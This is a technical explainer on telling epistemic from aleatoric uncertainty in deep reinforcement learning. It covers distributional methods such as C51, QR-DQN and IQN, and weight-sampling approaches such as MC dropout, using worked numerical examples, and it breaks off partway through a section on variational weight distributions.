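# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning: weight sampling and return distributions

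## Two kinds of uncertainty about a return

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to predict how much reward each action will bring. These predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, which means the same action in the same situation can bring different rewards. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the agent has too little experience of an action to predict its results. More experience can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. An agent that confuses the two may keep playing a slot machine to learn about it long after there is nothing left to learn, or may mistake an action it has never tried for one that is merely risky.

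### States, returns and the DQN update

At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The environment responds with a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Later rewards count for less than early ones: a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. The return $Z$ is the discounted sum of rewards from a given state and action onward:

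$$Z(s,a) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 give a return of 1 + 0 + 8.1 = 9.1. A second attempt from the same state with the same action may give a different return, because rewards, state transitions and the agent's own actions can all be random (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*). The return distribution gives the probability of each possible return for a given state, action and policy. Its mean is the Q-value, $Q(s,a)$.

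Most of the methods below build on the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained to play seven video games from the pixels on the screen. The network takes in a state and puts out one Q-value for each action. As the agent plays, it stores every step $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, and training draws random batches from that store. Consecutive steps of a game resemble one another closely, and the random draws break up the resemblance. For each stored step the training procedure computes a target,

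$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

and nudges the weights of the network so that $Q(s,a)$ moves toward it.

Suppose the reward was 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the network currently estimates the values of the two actions in the next state as 5 and 4. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the current estimate of $Q(s,a)$ is 4, the error is 1.5, and an update that closes a tenth of the gap raises the estimate to 4.15. But the 5 is itself a prediction. If the better action in the next state actually returns 2 on average, the right target was 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the update moved the estimate the wrong way.

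This kind of target is called bootstrapped because it adds a reward to the network's own prediction for the next state. (Statisticians use "bootstrap" differently, to mean resampling a data set.) In ordinary supervised learning the targets are fixed before training begins, but here they depend on the network's weights, as Mnih and colleagues note. DQN agents usually take the prediction from a frozen copy of the network and refresh the copy at intervals, which makes the target more stable but not more accurate.

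DQN learns only the mean return. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, contrasts it with distributional Q-learning, which learns a probability distribution over returns. Quantile networks, for example, do this by outputting many quantiles of the return. The full distribution captures only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) stresses that it describes the intrinsic randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself.

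### The same gamble, tried 2 times and 1,000 times

Suppose a machine gives 10 points or nothing, each with probability one half. The agent does not know the odds. The game ends after one pull, so the return is the reward from that pull.

One agent has pulled the lever twice and won once, while another has pulled it 1,000 times and won 500 times. Both have seen an average payout of 5, so a DQN trained on either record would settle near the same Q-value. Neither agent can predict the next payout, which has a standard deviation of 5 points around its mean no matter how many times the lever has been pulled. This spread is the aleatoric uncertainty. A policy that picks actions partly at random also adds to the spread of the return, and *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) counts this as aleatoric uncertainty too.

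The two agents differ in how far they can trust their estimate of 5. Two pulls of a fair machine give two losses a quarter of the time and two wins another quarter, so the first agent could easily have seen an average of 0 or 10. The average of $n$ payouts has a standard deviation of $5/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 3.5 points for two pulls and 0.16 for a thousand. This uncertainty about the return distribution itself (here, the machine's odds) is epistemic, and it shrinks with more pulls.

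The difference matters once the agent can choose what to do next. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) concede that someone who must make a single prediction immediately may have no use for it, but they argue that it matters when a decision-maker can refuse, wait, or act to gather information. A reinforcement learning agent gathers information with every action. Epistemic uncertainty has to guide its exploration, because another thousand pulls of a slot machine with well-known odds would teach it almost nothing.

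### Prior, posterior and weight sample

Bayesian inference gives a way to put a number on what the agent has yet to learn. It begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before any data arrive. Each hypothesis also implies some probability for the data that the agent then sees. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis in the light of the data:

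$$p(\text{hypothesis} \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{hypothesis}) \times p(\text{data} \mid \text{hypothesis}).$$

Each hypothesis about the machine is a possible value of its winning probability, and a simple prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In the table for this example, the epistemic column gives the variance of the average payout across the probabilities that remain plausible, and the aleatoric column gives the variance of a single payout for a given probability, averaged over those same probabilities.

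| Pulls | Wins | Variance of the next payout | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 16.67 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 20.00 | 5.00 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 25 | 24.98 | 0.02 |

The total uncertainty can stay the same while the epistemic part changes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two coins, one known to be fair and one about which nothing is known. Both lead to a prediction of one half for heads, because averaging over the hypotheses removes the distinction. Isolating the epistemic part therefore requires looking at the hypotheses before averaging them. Picking only the most probable hypothesis, which is close to what ordinary training of a single DQN does, does not help either.

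The aleatoric column rises with experience even though the machine never changed. It starts low because after two pulls the posterior still gives some weight to lopsided machines, whose payouts are less random (one that wins nine times in ten has a payout variance of only 9). The aleatoric figure is therefore also an estimate, and a poor one when data are scarce.

*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) treats each setting of a neural network's weights as one hypothesis about how states and actions map to the quantiles of the return, and begins from a normal prior centred on zero. As a sanity check, the paper considers two extremes. With no data, all the variance in its scheme is epistemic, and with infinite data, all of it is aleatoric. The machine's variance is also all aleatoric with infinite data, but some of it is already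 aleatoric with no data, as the top row of the table shows. The two differ because weights centred on zero give every quantile the same average value before training, which leaves no aleatoric spread, whereas a flat prior over winning chances already assumes that the machine pays at random.

The data for the posterior are the transitions in the replay buffer. A weight sample is one complete set of weights drawn from the posterior or an approximation to it. Large networks need an approximation because nobody can compute their exact posterior, and dropout and ensembles are two common choices. For the machine, three draws of the winning chance after two pulls might be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, with average payouts of 3, 5 and 8. After a thousand pulls, they might be 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Draws vary less where the data constrain them more. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the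 Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) uses this variation by making a new draw for each episode. The agent samples a plausible version of the process that generated its transitions, then fits a value network to it.

This family of methods estimates aleatoric uncertainty from the return distribution and epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between weight samples.

This approach can measure disagreement in different ways. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, apply it to a bandit task with several gambling machines whose payout distributions change from time to time. They estimate aleatoric uncertainty with a running estimate of the variance of each machine's return, and epistemic uncertainty with the variance of the predicted means across an ensemble. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026),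 on running electricity distribution networks, compares whole return distributions. It averages several of them quantile by quantile and measures how far each lies from the average, so two predictions with the same mean but different shapes still count as disagreeing. Its aleatoric part is the average of the distributions' variances.

### What the agent observes

Suppose a lamp behind the machine's panel determines the payout, which is 10 points when the lamp is on and nothing when it is off. The lamp is on half the time. An agent that cannot see the lamp faces the gamble described above, and no number of pulls will make the next one predictable. If the agent can see the lamp, the randomness disappears, because there are now two states, each with a fixed payout. The agent may also have more to learn for a while, because the 1,000 old records do not show whether the lamp was on.

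Randomness from a hidden variable counts as aleatoric until the agent observes that variable. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both uncertainties in classifiers, turns this into a practical rule: collecting more samples reduces epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each sample reduces aleatoric uncertainty and can increase epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither notion is absolute, and they quote the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen as saying that an uncertainty may be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another.

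Atari games can look random to an agent even when the emulator is deterministic, as it was in the experiments of Bellemare and colleagues. This is partly due to state aliasing, in which different internal states of the emulator produce the same picture. Mnih and colleagues had earlier addressed this by feeding their network the last four frames instead of one, but extra frames do not always help. In Pong, the exact moment a reward arrives depends on internal registers that never appear on the screen, so the timing looks random only to an agent that cannot read them. As a result, the distributional agent of Bellemare and colleagues predicted a return distribution with two peaks over five consecutive frames.

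With a simulator, researchers can test for aliasing directly. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) saves copies of the environment at up to 16 visits to what looks like one state and restarts from each copy many times. He then measures how much the average return varies between copies, relative to the total spread of returns. A large ratio suggests that the observation hides something that affects the return.

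The choice of network raises a similar problem, because a network too small to represent the true return distribution will make errors that no amount of data removes. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that some schools of thought call these errors aleatoric because they are irreducible for that class of model, while others call them epistemic because a better model would remove them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call them epistemic and add that they can be small for models as flexible as neural networks. Weight sampling cannot detect these errors, since every weight sample shares the same architecture.

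### Which data, and which states

If epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more data can reduce, "more data" must also include data from places not yet observed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to the definition without this condition. Observations can be taken at two places. At the first, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to anything else. At the second, every observation equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. All the training data come from the first place, and the task is to predict an observation at the second. By the field's standard measure, all of the uncertainty in this prediction is epistemic. More coin flips leave it at exactly one bit, but a single observation at the second place removes it. This problem is common in reinforcement learning because the policy determines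 which transitions enter the replay buffer, so an agent that always turns left never learns about the corridor on the right.

That corridor contains out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, states, which are unlike those in the training data. Unfamiliarity comes in degrees and is separate from risk. The machine with 1,000 recorded pulls is familiar but still a gamble, while an unvisited room may be safe. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require an epistemic estimate to fall as the agent trains longer in one environment and to be higher in environments very different from that one. Their tests of the second requirement range from mild disturbances of the states, actions or dynamics to states that are pure noise.

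A single distributional network does not meet these demands by itself. Clements and colleagues warn that its quantile values are poorly determined on unfamiliar states, and that this error affects the spread of the predicted distribution. A wide distribution may then reflect either a risky state or one the agent has rarely visited, and the output of one network isn't enough to tell which.

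## Learning a return distribution

The network must predict a return distribution under each weight sample before those distributions can be compared. Methods differ in what the network outputs, and that choice affects how wide the predicted distribution is.

### The distributional Bellman equation

A DQN target adds a reward to a discounted number, whereas a distributional target adds a reward to a discounted distribution. Bellemare and colleagues write the relation as

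$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A'),$$

where the $D$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Three things on the right are random: the reward, the next state and action, and the return that follows from them.

Suppose an action always pays 1 and then leads, with equal probability, to a state whose return is always 0 or to one whose return is always 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from the action is either 1 or 10. A DQN would learn the mean of 5.5, a return that never occurs, while the distributional update keeps both outcomes.

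For a fixed policy, repeating this update from any starting guess converges to the true return distributions. Bellemare and colleagues proved this using the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile (the 1-Wasserstein distance is the average gap). Each update multiplies the distance between two guesses by at most $\gamma$. For example, guaranteed returns of 0 and 10 are 10 apart, and discounting by 0.9 brings them to 9 apart. Total variation ignores how far apart the outcomes lie, so it would give the maximum distance both before and after discounting.

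The proof assumes that the agent can store any distribution exactly. But a network has a limited number of outputs, so each method must replace the target with a distribution that those outputs can represent, a step called projection.

### Four representations

C51, the algorithm of Bellemare and colleagues, fixes a row of evenly spaced return values (51 of them, hence the name) and learns a probability for each. Targets rarely land exactly on these values. If a target $x$ falls between the neighbours $z_k$ and $z_{k+1}$, the projection gives the lower one the share

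$$\frac{z_{k+1}-x}{z_{k+1}-z_k}$$

of the probability and the upper one the rest. A target of 3.5 between fixed values of 2 and 4 puts a quarter of its probability on 2 and three quarters on 4. Targets beyond either end of the row go to the end value. Training then reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions, between the projected target and the prediction.

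QR-DQN, from Dabney and colleagues, does the reverse: it gives $N$ values the fixed probability $1/N$ each and learns where the values lie. Each value has to stand for a slice of the distribution. The median of the slice does this with the smallest 1-Wasserstein error, so output $i$ aims at the quantile level in the middle of its slice,

$$\tau_i = \frac{2i-1}{2N}.$$

Five outputs aim at the levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

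Implicit quantile networks (IQN) take any quantile level between 0 and 1 as an extra input and output the return at that level. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) uses IQN for simulated driving at road junctions. Training draws random levels, some for the current prediction and some for the target, and compares each predicted return with each target return.

A Gaussian head is simpler, with one output for the mean $\mu$ and one for the variance $\sigma^2$. Dabney and colleagues trace the approach to work by Morimura and others in 2010, who fitted Gaussian and Laplace distributions by reducing the KL divergence from the target. For a sampled return $z$, a common training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which up to a constant is

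$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a given mean, its average is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error, so the second output learns the variance.

### Quantile regression step by step

QR-DQN and IQN learn their values by quantile regression. For a sampled return $z$ and a current estimate $\theta$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(z-\theta) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(z-\theta) & \text{if } z \ge \theta,\\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta - z) & \text{if } z < \theta. \end{cases}$$

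A return above the estimate raises the estimate by $\tau$ times the learning rate, and a return below it lowers the estimate by $1-\tau$ times the learning rate, regardless of the size of the error.

Suppose a gamble returns 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise, and the estimate starts at 5 with $\tau = 0.1$. Ten typical plays give eight returns of 10 and two of 0. In units of the learning rate, each 10 raises the estimate by 0.1 and each 0 lowers it by 0.9, for a net change of $0.8 - 1.8 = -1$. The estimate keeps falling until it reaches 0. With $\tau = 0.3$, the same ten plays give a net change of $2.4 - 1.4 = +1$, and the estimate rises to 10.

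In general, if $F(\theta)$ is the fraction of returns below the estimate, the average push is

$$\tau\,(1-F(\theta)) - (1-\tau)\,F(\theta) = \tau - F(\theta).$$

The estimate rises when the fraction of returns below it is less than $\tau$, falls when the fraction is greater than $\tau$, and settles where the two are equal. When returns take discrete values, as they do here, the fraction may never equal $\tau$. The estimate then settles at the value where the fraction jumps past $\tau$.

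An agent that learns from single transitions does not wait for the full return. It replaces $z$ with bootstrapped targets, one for each quantile of the next state, and averages the pushes:

$$\theta_i(s) \leftarrow \theta_i(s) + \alpha\Big(\tau_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{r + \gamma\theta_j(s') < \theta_i(s)\}\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. This update is quantile temporal-difference learning for a fixed policy.

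### Reading variance and CVaR from the output

The gamble has a mean of 8 and a variance of $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 10^2 = 16$. A quantile network estimates the variance by taking the variance of its output values, so the estimate depends on how many values it outputs.

| Outputs | Quantile levels | Values learned | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 0, 10, 10, 10 | 7.5 | 18.75 |
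| 5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8 | 16 |

Five outputs get the variance right because the bad outcome fills exactly one of the five slices. With four outputs, the bad outcome takes up a quarter of the learned distribution instead of a fifth, and with two it disappears. Larger networks can also miss a bad outcome if it is rare enough. If an action returns −1,000 with probability 0.002 and 10 otherwise, the variance of its return is about 2,036. The lowest quantile level in a network with 200 quantiles is 0.0025, which is above 0.002, so a perfectly trained network gives 10 for every quantile and a variance of zero.

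For C51, the variance is the probability-weighted sum of the squared distances between the fixed return values and the distribution's mean. With IQN, Hoel and colleagues compute the return at evenly spaced quantile levels and take the variance of the results. A Gaussian head outputs the variance directly.

Variance treats good and bad surprises alike. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns (here $\alpha$ is no longer the learning rate):

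$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the quantile at level $\tau$. For the gamble, the mean of the worst fifth is 0. A second gamble that returns 16 with probability 0.2 and 6 otherwise has the same mean of 8 and the same variance of 16, but the mean of its worst fifth is 6.

With five quantiles, averaging the lowest two gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.4} = 5$. An IQN agent can sample quantile levels between 0 and $\alpha$ and average the predicted returns. For C51, CVaR is the weighted mean of the lowest fixed values, counting probability from the bottom up until the total reaches $\alpha$. A Gaussian head gives CVaR by formula, but the formula assumes that returns are normally distributed. For the first gamble, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives a mean of about 2.4 for the worst fifth of returns instead of 0, and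 it assigns a 31% chance to returns above 10, which are impossible.

### What else widens or narrows the distribution

The projection can add variance even when the environment is deterministic. When C51 splits a return that is always 3.5 between 2 and 4, the result has a variance of 0.75. Bootstrapping carries this variance back to earlier states, where the next projection adds more. With 51 values between −10 and 10, neighbouring values are 0.4 apart and one projection can add a variance of up to 0.04. Discounting multiplies variance by $\gamma^2$ at each step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the total can build up to $0.04/(1-0.99^2)$, or about 2.

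Quantile networks do not blur deterministic returns in this way, but QR-DQN's usual loss introduces a different error when returns vary. The slope of the quantile loss jumps at zero error, so Dabney and colleagues also tried a smoothed version, the quantile Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold $\kappa$. With this loss, QR-DQN reached a median Atari score of 211%, against 178% for C51, on a scale where 100% is human performance. The smoothing also shifts the values to which the estimates converge. With $\kappa = 1$, the five estimates for the gamble converge to about 0.44, 9.42, 9.75, 9.89 and 9.97. Their variance is 13.9, which is 13% too low, and more data does not correct this error.

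The choice of projection can visibly change the predicted distribution far from the training data. In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2023) fitted a categorical model (the type C51 uses) and a quantile model to the same one-dimensional data. The two models gave clearly different distributions where data were sparse, which is also where uncertainty about the weights distorts the spread.

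A changing policy is another source of spread. A return distribution describes one policy, but the target in C51 and QR-DQN uses whichever next action currently has the highest mean. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always returns 0, and the other returns $1+\epsilon$ or $-1+\epsilon$ with equal probability, for a small $\epsilon$. The second action is slightly better on average, but an error of $2\epsilon$ in its predicted returns is enough to make the agent prefer the first. The distribution passed back to the previous state then changes from two peaks, with a standard deviation of 1, to a single value. The means still converge quickly in this setting, but the distributions need not converge.

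### Where quantile learning settles

With a fixed policy and plenty of data, quantile learning converges, but generally not to the true return distribution. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proved that the version with a separate table entry for each state converges with probability 1 to fixed points of the projected Bellman update. These are sets of quantiles that stay the same after another update and projection. Each projection discards some information about the distribution, and bootstrapping compounds this loss of information.

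The error can be large, as in their two-state example, where one state gives a reward of 2 at each step, the other gives −1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A return of 20 would require the agent to stay in the better state forever, which has probability zero. With two quantiles, the learned distribution for that state still places half its probability on 20. The upper quantile is its own bootstrap target, so it converges to the solution of $\theta = 2 + 0.9\,\theta$, which is $\theta = 20$. The other quantiles bootstrap from it and are also too high. With 100 quantiles, one is still 20, but the overall distribution is close to the true one.

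For rewards between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, Rowland and colleagues bound the 1-Wasserstein error of the fixed point by

$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{2N(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and 200 quantiles, the bound is 0.25 for $\gamma = 0.9$, where returns range from 0 to 10. For $\gamma = 0.99$, where returns range from 0 to 100, the bound is 25, which guarantees very little. These are worst cases. If everything after the first step is deterministic, the bound for $\gamma = 0.99$ also falls to 0.25. C51's type of projection keeps adding error even in a deterministic environment, so Rowland and colleagues suggest quantiles for environments with mostly deterministic transitions.

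Sometimes the updates have no single fixed point. Clements and colleagues use the levels $i/(N+1)$ instead of midpoints, so with four outputs the lowest level is 0.2, which equals the chance that the gamble returns 0. Any value between 0 and 10 for the lowest output then has the right fraction of returns below it. The average update is zero throughout that interval, so the estimate drifts at random, and the variance of the four outputs can range from 0 to 18.75. Rowland and colleagues saw this kind of drift in a small environment with fixed rewards and random transitions.

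More quantiles bring the fixed point closer to the true return distribution but take longer to learn. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a well-chosen schedule of learning rates, the largest quantile error relative to the fixed point scales as $\sqrt{N/T}$ for $N$ quantiles after $T$ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many quantiles need roughly four times as many updates for the same accuracy. Updates move extreme quantiles, on which CVaR depends, toward their targets more slowly on average, but these updates are also less noisy. The result assumes a fixed policy, a table of states, and rewards with a smooth probability density, so it doesn't apply to a gamble that pays either 0 or 10. Neither analysis covers a neural network whose policy changes as it learns.

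### Why a wrong shape can still score well

These agents usually choose the action with the highest mean return, so an error in the shape of the predicted distribution does not affect their behaviour if it leaves the ranking of the means unchanged. A network that predicts a certain return of 8 for the gamble will act like one that predicts 0 or 10 with the right probabilities. The two will get the same score, even though the first predicts a variance of 0 instead of 16. C51's projection also adds to the variance of a target while preserving its mean, as long as the target is within C51's range.

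Learning quantiles can also improve the estimate of the mean. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compares quantile temporal-difference learning with ordinary temporal-difference learning, which tracks only the mean. The comparison used nine small environments, combining three kinds of transitions with three kinds of rewards, and no neural networks. With 128 quantiles and 1,000 updates, averaging the quantiles gave a more accurate estimate of the mean when rewards had heavy tails or when rewards were fixed but transitions were random. Ordinary temporal-difference learning was far more accurate in the fully deterministic environment.

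The advantage comes from the limited size of each update. An extreme reward can change an ordinary estimate by a large amount, but it moves a quantile by no more than one learning-rate step. The drawback is a bias in the mean, because a finite set of $N$ quantiles does not determine it exactly. This bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, and the experiments also suggest that using too few quantiles can make the mean less accurate.

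It is less clear why distributional methods do so well with deep networks. *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) noted that the empirical support came largely from deep reinforcement learning and that theoretical reasons were comparatively scarce. One common hypothesis is that predicting a whole distribution gives the network more to learn from than predicting a single number. If so, the agent could benefit even from predicting an inaccurate distribution, so a high score is weak evidence that the predicted distribution has the right shape. Testing the shape requires comparing the prediction with returns sampled from the environment.

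### Choosing a representation for uncertainty

A Gaussian head is a reasonable choice when only the mean and variance matter. It needs two outputs per action and no preset range of returns, and its variance can reflect a rare disaster that falls between quantile levels. It is a poor choice for CVaR when returns have several peaks or a long tail on one side.

C51 can represent several peaks and can give a rare outcome its own small probability, but the user must choose the range of returns in advance. If the range has to include a return of −1,000 as well as ordinary returns near 10, the 51 evenly spaced values lie about 20 apart, which blurs the differences between ordinary returns. The added spread also makes C51 less suitable for nearly deterministic environments, where the aleatoric estimate should be close to zero.

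QR-DQN needs no preset range, and its values concentrate where the returns are, so it is a good default for variance and for moderate CVaR levels such as the worst tenth. The number of quantiles should depend on the rarest outcome that matters. With $N$ quantiles, the lowest level is $1/(2N)$, so an outcome with probability 0.002 needs more than 250 quantiles to appear. For a variance in the units of the return, the Huber threshold should also be small compared with the differences between returns.

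IQN is the most flexible choice when the relevant risk level may change after training, because the same network can estimate returns for the worst tenth or the worst hundredth of outcomes. Its estimates in the far tail are still based on limited training. If training draws quantile levels uniformly, only one draw in 500 falls below 0.002, so the network must generalize from other levels across most of that region.

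## Sampling network weights

Sampling the weights of a quantile network requires a posterior over those weights, which in turn requires a likelihood. Quantile regression is defined by a loss instead.

### From quantile loss to likelihood

For a Gaussian head the training loss is already a negative log-likelihood. For quantile networks, Clements and colleagues use the asymmetric Laplace distribution. If the network predicts $y$ for the quantile at level $\tau$, this distribution gives a sampled return $z$ the density

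$$f_\tau(z-y) = \frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{\sigma_D}\exp\left(-\frac{\rho_\tau(z-y)}{\sigma_D}\right),$$

where $\rho_\tau$ is the quantile loss and $\sigma_D$ is a length scale in the units of the return. The density peaks at $z=y$ and falls off exponentially on both sides, at different rates unless $\tau$ is 0.5. Its negative logarithm is the quantile loss divided by $\sigma_D$, plus a constant. The weights that minimize the quantile loss are therefore the ones that make the observed returns most probable.

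A normal prior on the weights $\theta$, centred on zero with variance $\lambda$, completes the posterior. For $N$ outputs $y_i(\theta)$ and $n$ sampled returns $z_j$, it is

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\lambda} - \frac{1}{\sigma_D}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho_{\tau_i}(z_j - y_i(\theta))\right).$$

Real returns do not follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution, and this affects the width of the posterior. Suppose that one output can move freely and that $h$ is the density of returns at the true quantile. After $n$ returns, the posterior variance of that output is roughly $\sigma_D/(nh)$, while the variance of its estimate across fresh data sets is $\tau(1-\tau)/(nh^2)$. The two agree only if $\sigma_D = \tau(1-\tau)/h$. For normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 5, the length scale $\sigma_D$ would have to be about 3.1 for the median but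 1.9 for the quantile at level 0.01, so no single value suits both. The likelihood also counts every return $N$ times, once per output, which tends to make the posterior too narrow for weights that all the outputs share.

Even so, this posterior narrows roughly in proportion to $1/n$ as returns accumulate. If a method is meant to sample from it, the spread of its samples should shrink at the same rate.

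### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every training step. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to keep dropout on at prediction time and treat each random pattern as a weight sample. Charpentier and colleagues apply this to a DQN by running the network $K$ times on the same state, with a new pattern each time, and taking the variance of the mean predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. The method needs only one network and one training run. *When to ASK* (2026), on reinforcement learning agents that get help from a language model when they are uncertain, still uses dropout as a lightweight alternative to an ensemble.

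The main objection is that the variance of the predictions need not shrink as data accumulate, which a network with a single weight is enough to show. Suppose a random switch keeps the weight with probability 0.5, so the network predicts either $\theta$ or 0, and the observed returns average 10. The weight affects the error only when it is kept, and the squared loss is then lowest at $\theta = 10$. Without weight decay, the fitted weight is therefore 10, and the predictions are 0 or 10 with equal probability. Their variance is 25 after either 10 or 10,000 observations. With a noise variance of 25 and a flat prior, the exact posterior for the mean has a variance of $25/n$, which is 2.5 after 10 observations and 0.0025 after 10,000.

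More units make the variance smaller but do not make it depend on the data. For $d$ units and a drop rate of $p$, the standard deviation of the prediction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{d(1-p)}}$$

times its mean. A hundred units at a drop rate of 0.5 give a variance of 0.98, again for any number of observations. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) points out that the variance also ignores how much the observed returns vary, and that it grows with the square of their average. An action with an average return of 100 gets 100 times the variance of an action with an average return of 10, even if the agent has tried both equally often. An action whose returns average 0 gets none at all.

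Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the point to every architecture. They prove that dropout training with a fixed rate gives the same distribution of predictions if the whole data set is duplicated, so the predictions are just as spread out after a thousand identical observations as after one. They also show that an agent choosing between two slot machines, one slightly better than the other, keeps returning to the worse one at a rate that never drops to zero. This happens because all the units behind the better machine's estimate may switch off together, and the probability of this does not fall with experience.

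#### Can a learned dropout rate fix this?

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that the drop rate has to fall toward zero as data accumulate, and they let the network learn it. For one layer of $d$ units, leaving out a penalty on large weights, their training loss is

$$\text{average negative log-likelihood} \;-\; \frac{d}{n}\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

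The entropy $H(p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$ and pushes the drop rate up, while the likelihood pushes it down because dropping units makes the predictions worse. The factor $1/n$ weakens the upward push as observations accumulate.

Gal and colleagues tested this on noisy points along a straight line, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned rates were near 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty also fell as the number of points grew. They also used it in a model of a cart with a swinging pendulum, which an agent learned to balance. Uncertainty about the dynamics decreased from episode to episode, and the agent matched the reward of an earlier version with a fixed rate of 0.1.

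Applying the same loss to the example above gives a stricter test, because the exact answer is known. With one unit and a noise variance of 25, the loss reduces to $2p - H(p)/n$, which is lowest at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{2n}}.$$

The table compares the resulting variances with the exact posterior, and adds the same calculation for 100 units.

| Observations | Exact posterior | Fixed rate, 1 unit | Fixed rate, 100 units | Learned rate, 1 unit | Learned rate, 100 units |
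|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 0.98 | 0.0000002 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 25 | 0.98 | practically 0 | 0.09 |

A learned rate makes the variance fall, which resolves the original complaint, but the speed depends on the number of units. With one unit, the variance nearly vanishes after ten observations, while with 100 units, a thousand times more data reduces it only about tenfold. Osband and colleagues similarly caution that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but with no guarantee of how quickly or closely it approaches exact Bayesian inference.

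The deeper limitation of MC dropout is the shape of its approximate posterior. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) notes that dropout on two weights always produces four isolated points, whether the true posterior has one peak or several. *Masked Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) instead infers an actual posterior over the on-off patterns from the data, and proves that the model's posterior concentrates at close to the best possible rate.

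### Variational weight distributions

Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and others introduced in 2015, replaces every weight with a normal distribution. It stores a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. At each training step the algorithm draws a standard normal number $\varepsilon$ for every weight, sets $\theta = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ and computes the loss with those weights. Gradient descent then adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to minimize

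$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log p(D \mid \theta)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right),$$

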